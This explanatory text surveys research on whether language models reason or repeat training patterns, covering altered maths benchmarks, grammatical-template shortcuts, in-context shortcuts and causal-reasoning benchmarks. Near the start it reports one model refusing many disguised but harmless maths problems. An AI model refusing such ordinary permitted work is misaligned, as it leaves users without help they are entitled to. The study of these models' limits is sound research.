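Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, altered the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some changes were mild, such as adding "not not" before adjectives or swapping words for their opposites and supplying a glossary. Others reversed every word, interleaved two problems letter by letter, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. Where a change needed explaining, the researchers included the rule for undoing it in the prompt and told the model to restore the text before solving the problem. They collected 8 answers per problem from each of three commercial models and 16 from each of five open ones.

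Average accuracy fell by 3 per cent for GPT-5.4, 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 54 per cent for the open models. It also fell by 52 per cent for Claude 4.6 Opus, but mainly because that model refused to answer many of the disguised prompts, and refusals should not be counted as failures of reasoning.

The large drops don't show that the open models had memorised the wording of maths problems, because those models may have failed to restore the text and never reached the mathematics. All the models coped fairly well with changed words, and the open ones failed mostly on scrambled letters and grids, which may be hard to restore because a model processes text as tokens rather than letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99 per cent of one year's problems when the text snaked along the rows of a grid, but 65 per cent when it snaked along the columns. GPT-5.4's small drop is easier to interpret,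 since a model that depended on familiar phrasing should have done much worse on the altered text.

### Does sentence form trigger an answer?

Sentences about the same topic can share a typical grammatical pattern, so a model could learn to associate that pattern with a kind of answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question "Where is Paris located?" Replacing every word except "Paris" with another of the same grammatical type gives "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" This question is meaningless, but a model may still answer "France".

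To test this under control, they gave further training to OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own *template*, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The templates were neutral statements that one thing is related to another, so the wording gave no hint of the subject. The researchers then varied the prompts in five ways and tried each with the fact's own template and with one from another subject. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed the following shares of the facts correctly:

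| Prompt | Own template | Another subject's template |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms, which change the meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The antonyms hardly affected accuracy, while a template from another subject roughly halved it, even with the original words. If the model had only memorised which names go together, changing the template would have made no difference. But random words in the right template produced a correct answer only 13 per cent of the time, so the template alone was not enough. The Paris example is therefore more extreme than the typical result.

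This experiment shows that models can learn such a shortcut from data in which template and subject always match. To see whether they learn it from ordinary training data, Shaib and colleagues tested models on existing tasks, including judging the sentiment of tweets. When the template changed, accuracy with synonyms fell from 85 to 48 per cent for the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2 and from 69 to 36 per cent for GPT-4o. However, they defined a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, and sorting templates this way would produce some gap even if accuracy varied for unrelated reasons. They did not test reasoning models, and they call their GPT-4o result speculative because nobody outside OpenAI can confirm what that model was trained on.

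### Shortcuts in the prompt

A model can pick up a shortcut without any training if the user's examples contain one. Adapting to examples in the prompt is called *in-context learning*, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Suppose a doctor at the invented hospital asks a model to sort notes into groups A and B and supplies four examples:

| Note | Group |
|---|---|
| Portable scanner. Fever and a wet cough. | A |
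| Fixed scanner. Sprained wrist, breathing normal. | B |
| Portable scanner. High temperature, short of breath. | A |
| Fixed scanner. Routine check, no complaints. | B |
| Portable scanner. Broken hip, lungs clear. | ? |

The doctor means A to stand for suspected pneumonia, so the last note belongs in B. But two other rules fit all four examples equally well and put the last note in A. One assigns portable-scanner notes to A, and the other alternates between the groups. Nothing in the prompt makes these rules wrong, and a doctor who wanted to sort notes by scanner could have written the same examples.

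Calling the groups "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" would let the model use what it learned about the disease in training. The doctor could also rule out the scanner rule by adding a patient with fever and a cough who went to the fixed scanner, and could shuffle the examples so that the groups no longer alternate. To check which rule the model follows, the doctor can change "portable" to "fixed" in the last note and see whether the answer changes.

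Song, Li and colleagues (2024) survey many such cases in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*. The shortcut can be a word, a writing style, the position of a piece of text or a whole category, as when the examples pair cities with negative reviews and countries with positive ones. Models also tend to choose a label more often if it is more common among the examples. Several studies in the survey, which predate the current models, found larger models more susceptible to shortcuts, possibly because they are better at learning new rules from examples, including unintended ones.

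Better labels do not always help, because associations from training can also override the prompt. In another of the survey's examples, a model given a sentence about Bill Gates going to Microsoft Building 99 identifies him as the company's founder, although the sentence only describes a visit.

### Inferring causes from stated correlations

In 2023 and 2024, Zhijing Jin and colleagues published two benchmarks that test whether language models can reason about causes. *CLadder* has questions on all three levels of the causal hierarchy, with answers calculated from a fully specified causal model. *Corr2Cause* lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and the language model must decide whether a causal claim follows.

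A Corr2Cause question about the hospital might have as its premises that the marker, pneumonia and the opacity all correlate, but that the marker and the opacity are independent given pneumonia. The model has to decide whether it follows that pneumonia causes the opacity. It doesn't, because the claim has to hold in every causal graph that fits the premises, and in one of the three graphs that fit, the opacity causes pneumonia. A model that answers from medical knowledge would wrongly say that it follows.

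Early results were poor. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) lists an F1 score of 29 out of 100 for GPT-4, compared with 20 for random guessing. A smaller model trained on the benchmark's questions scored 95, but only 55 when the questions were paraphrased. GPT-3, also trained on them, fell from 86 to 47 when the variables were renamed. The two trained models had evidently learned regularities in how the questions were written.

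Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar then tried two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Without training on the benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65. When the researchers split the task into four prompts, one for each stage of the PC algorithm, the scores rose to 84 and 80. The single prompt had also listed the algorithm's steps, so these results show that the models could carry out a causal method described to them, not that they could choose it themselves. GPT-4's score came from the original benchmark study, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the models from that of the prompt.

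Results from 2026 differ sharply between benchmarks. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), no GPT model did clearly better than chance on CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions. GPT-5.6 Sol got 49.3 per cent right when answering directly and 52.1 per cent when allowed to reason, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, got 79.1 per cent. A random forest does no counterfactual reasoning, so the answers must be largely predictable from features of the questions, and a high score on CounterBench would be weak evidence of causal reasoning. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that can solve competition mathematics problems by reasoning but scores near chance here may interpret the questions differently from whoever wrote the answer key.

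*CausalDS* (2026) tests agents, meaning models that work through a data analysis in several steps. In one of its rankings, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 had 81.0 per cent. In another, the rates were 90.4 and 69.0 per cent. These figures are compatible with the CounterBench results, because an agent that can calculate from data faces a different task from a model that must give a one-word answer.

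### Recalling a cause and inferring one

A model can answer "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" by reproducing a sentence that appears in thousands of documents. The causal hierarchy allows this, because the documents include reports of experiments and statements about causes as well as descriptions of what occurs together. The answer is correct and useful, but it does not show that the model could work out an unfamiliar cause.

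A researcher can test whether a model is inferring an answer or recalling it by replacing familiar names with invented ones while keeping the causal structure, or by reversing a well-known relation and stating the reversal clearly. If accuracy depends on the names, the model is relying partly on recall. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) includes causal questions in a medical domain and in a nonsense domain. GPT-5.5 answered 60.9 per cent of the medical questions correctly and 44.7 per cent of the nonsense ones. Three smaller models without special training also did better on the medical questions, by 4 to 14 points. Recall would produce this gap, but the two sets of questions may differ in more than their names.

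Practice in the method, through training on simulated causal problems, also helped a model with 3 billion weights. Its score rose from 14.7 to 39.2 per cent in the nonsense domain, where it could hardly have recalled the answers. The gain was smaller in the medical domain, from 18.3 to 31.1 per cent.

Recall is still useful when the question is about the real world. A model trained on text about scanners can supply the knowledge needed to reject the causal graph in which markers cause pneumonia. But someone has to check that knowledge, because the model may repeat a common false belief just as readily.

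### The case for repetition

Language models may mostly repeat causal statements found in text, recalling similar passages when they appear to infer. This would explain why they are more accurate on facts whose terms often appear together, why unfamiliar names make causal questions harder for them, and why the models trained on Corr2Cause failed when its wording changed.

The most direct evidence compares a model's probabilities with counts from its training text. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, looked for related phrases in questions and their answers, and estimated the probability of an answer phrase y given a question phrase x as

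documents containing both x and y / occurrences of x

They then measured how closely the probabilities from Pythia, a family of open models, matched these estimates. The match was strongest for trivia questions, where it also grew with model size. It was weaker for exam questions that combine knowledge and reasoning, and not significant for translation.

Repetition can also affect the steps of a model's reasoning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, traced the tokens in models' written reasoning to co-occurrences in the training text. Associations with the words just before a token accounted for up to 67 per cent of the wrong tokens. This figure covers only errors, so a model that makes most of its mistakes this way could still reason correctly most of the time.

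### The case for general procedures

On the other reading, training on many worked examples teaches a model procedures that it can apply to new problems. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such procedures by examining which training documents a model's answers depended on. They asked each of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For each question and each of 5 million training documents, they estimated how much the probability of the model's answer would have changed if that document had counted slightly more in training.

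For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared among them, even when it was elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence the answers to other slope questions with different numbers. Many of the top documents explained how to calculate a slope, in formulas or code. A model that looked up stored answers would depend on different documents for different numbers.

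The study covers only three kinds of simple mathematics, all of which the models already did well, and it does not show that a procedure learned for one kind of problem carries over to another. Wang and colleagues' evidence for generalisation is weaker because they count any departure from the text's frequencies as generalisation. The Pythia models answered less than 5 per cent of school maths problems correctly, which means that many of those departures were mistakes.

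Reasoning models also receive training that rewards correct final answers, which discourages associations that lead to wrong ones. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlation or Causation* that this training reduced models' reliance on spurious features and made their answers depend more on their reasoning steps. Models trained only to imitate a reasoning model's output did not improve in the same way.

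The same model can both repeat familiar patterns and apply general procedures. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on common and rare versions of tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy, and with 99.9 per cent accuracy on the much rarer task of using the second letters. Earlier models had done far worse on some of the rare versions, so o1 had apparently learned more general procedures. Yet its accuracy in decoding a simple cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable, although the procedure was the same.

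On ordinary lists, o1 sorted words about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. On harder lists, where every word began with "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order, which is more common in text. An easy test on which a model scores close to 100 per cent can therefore fail to show that its accuracy depends on how common the task is in text.
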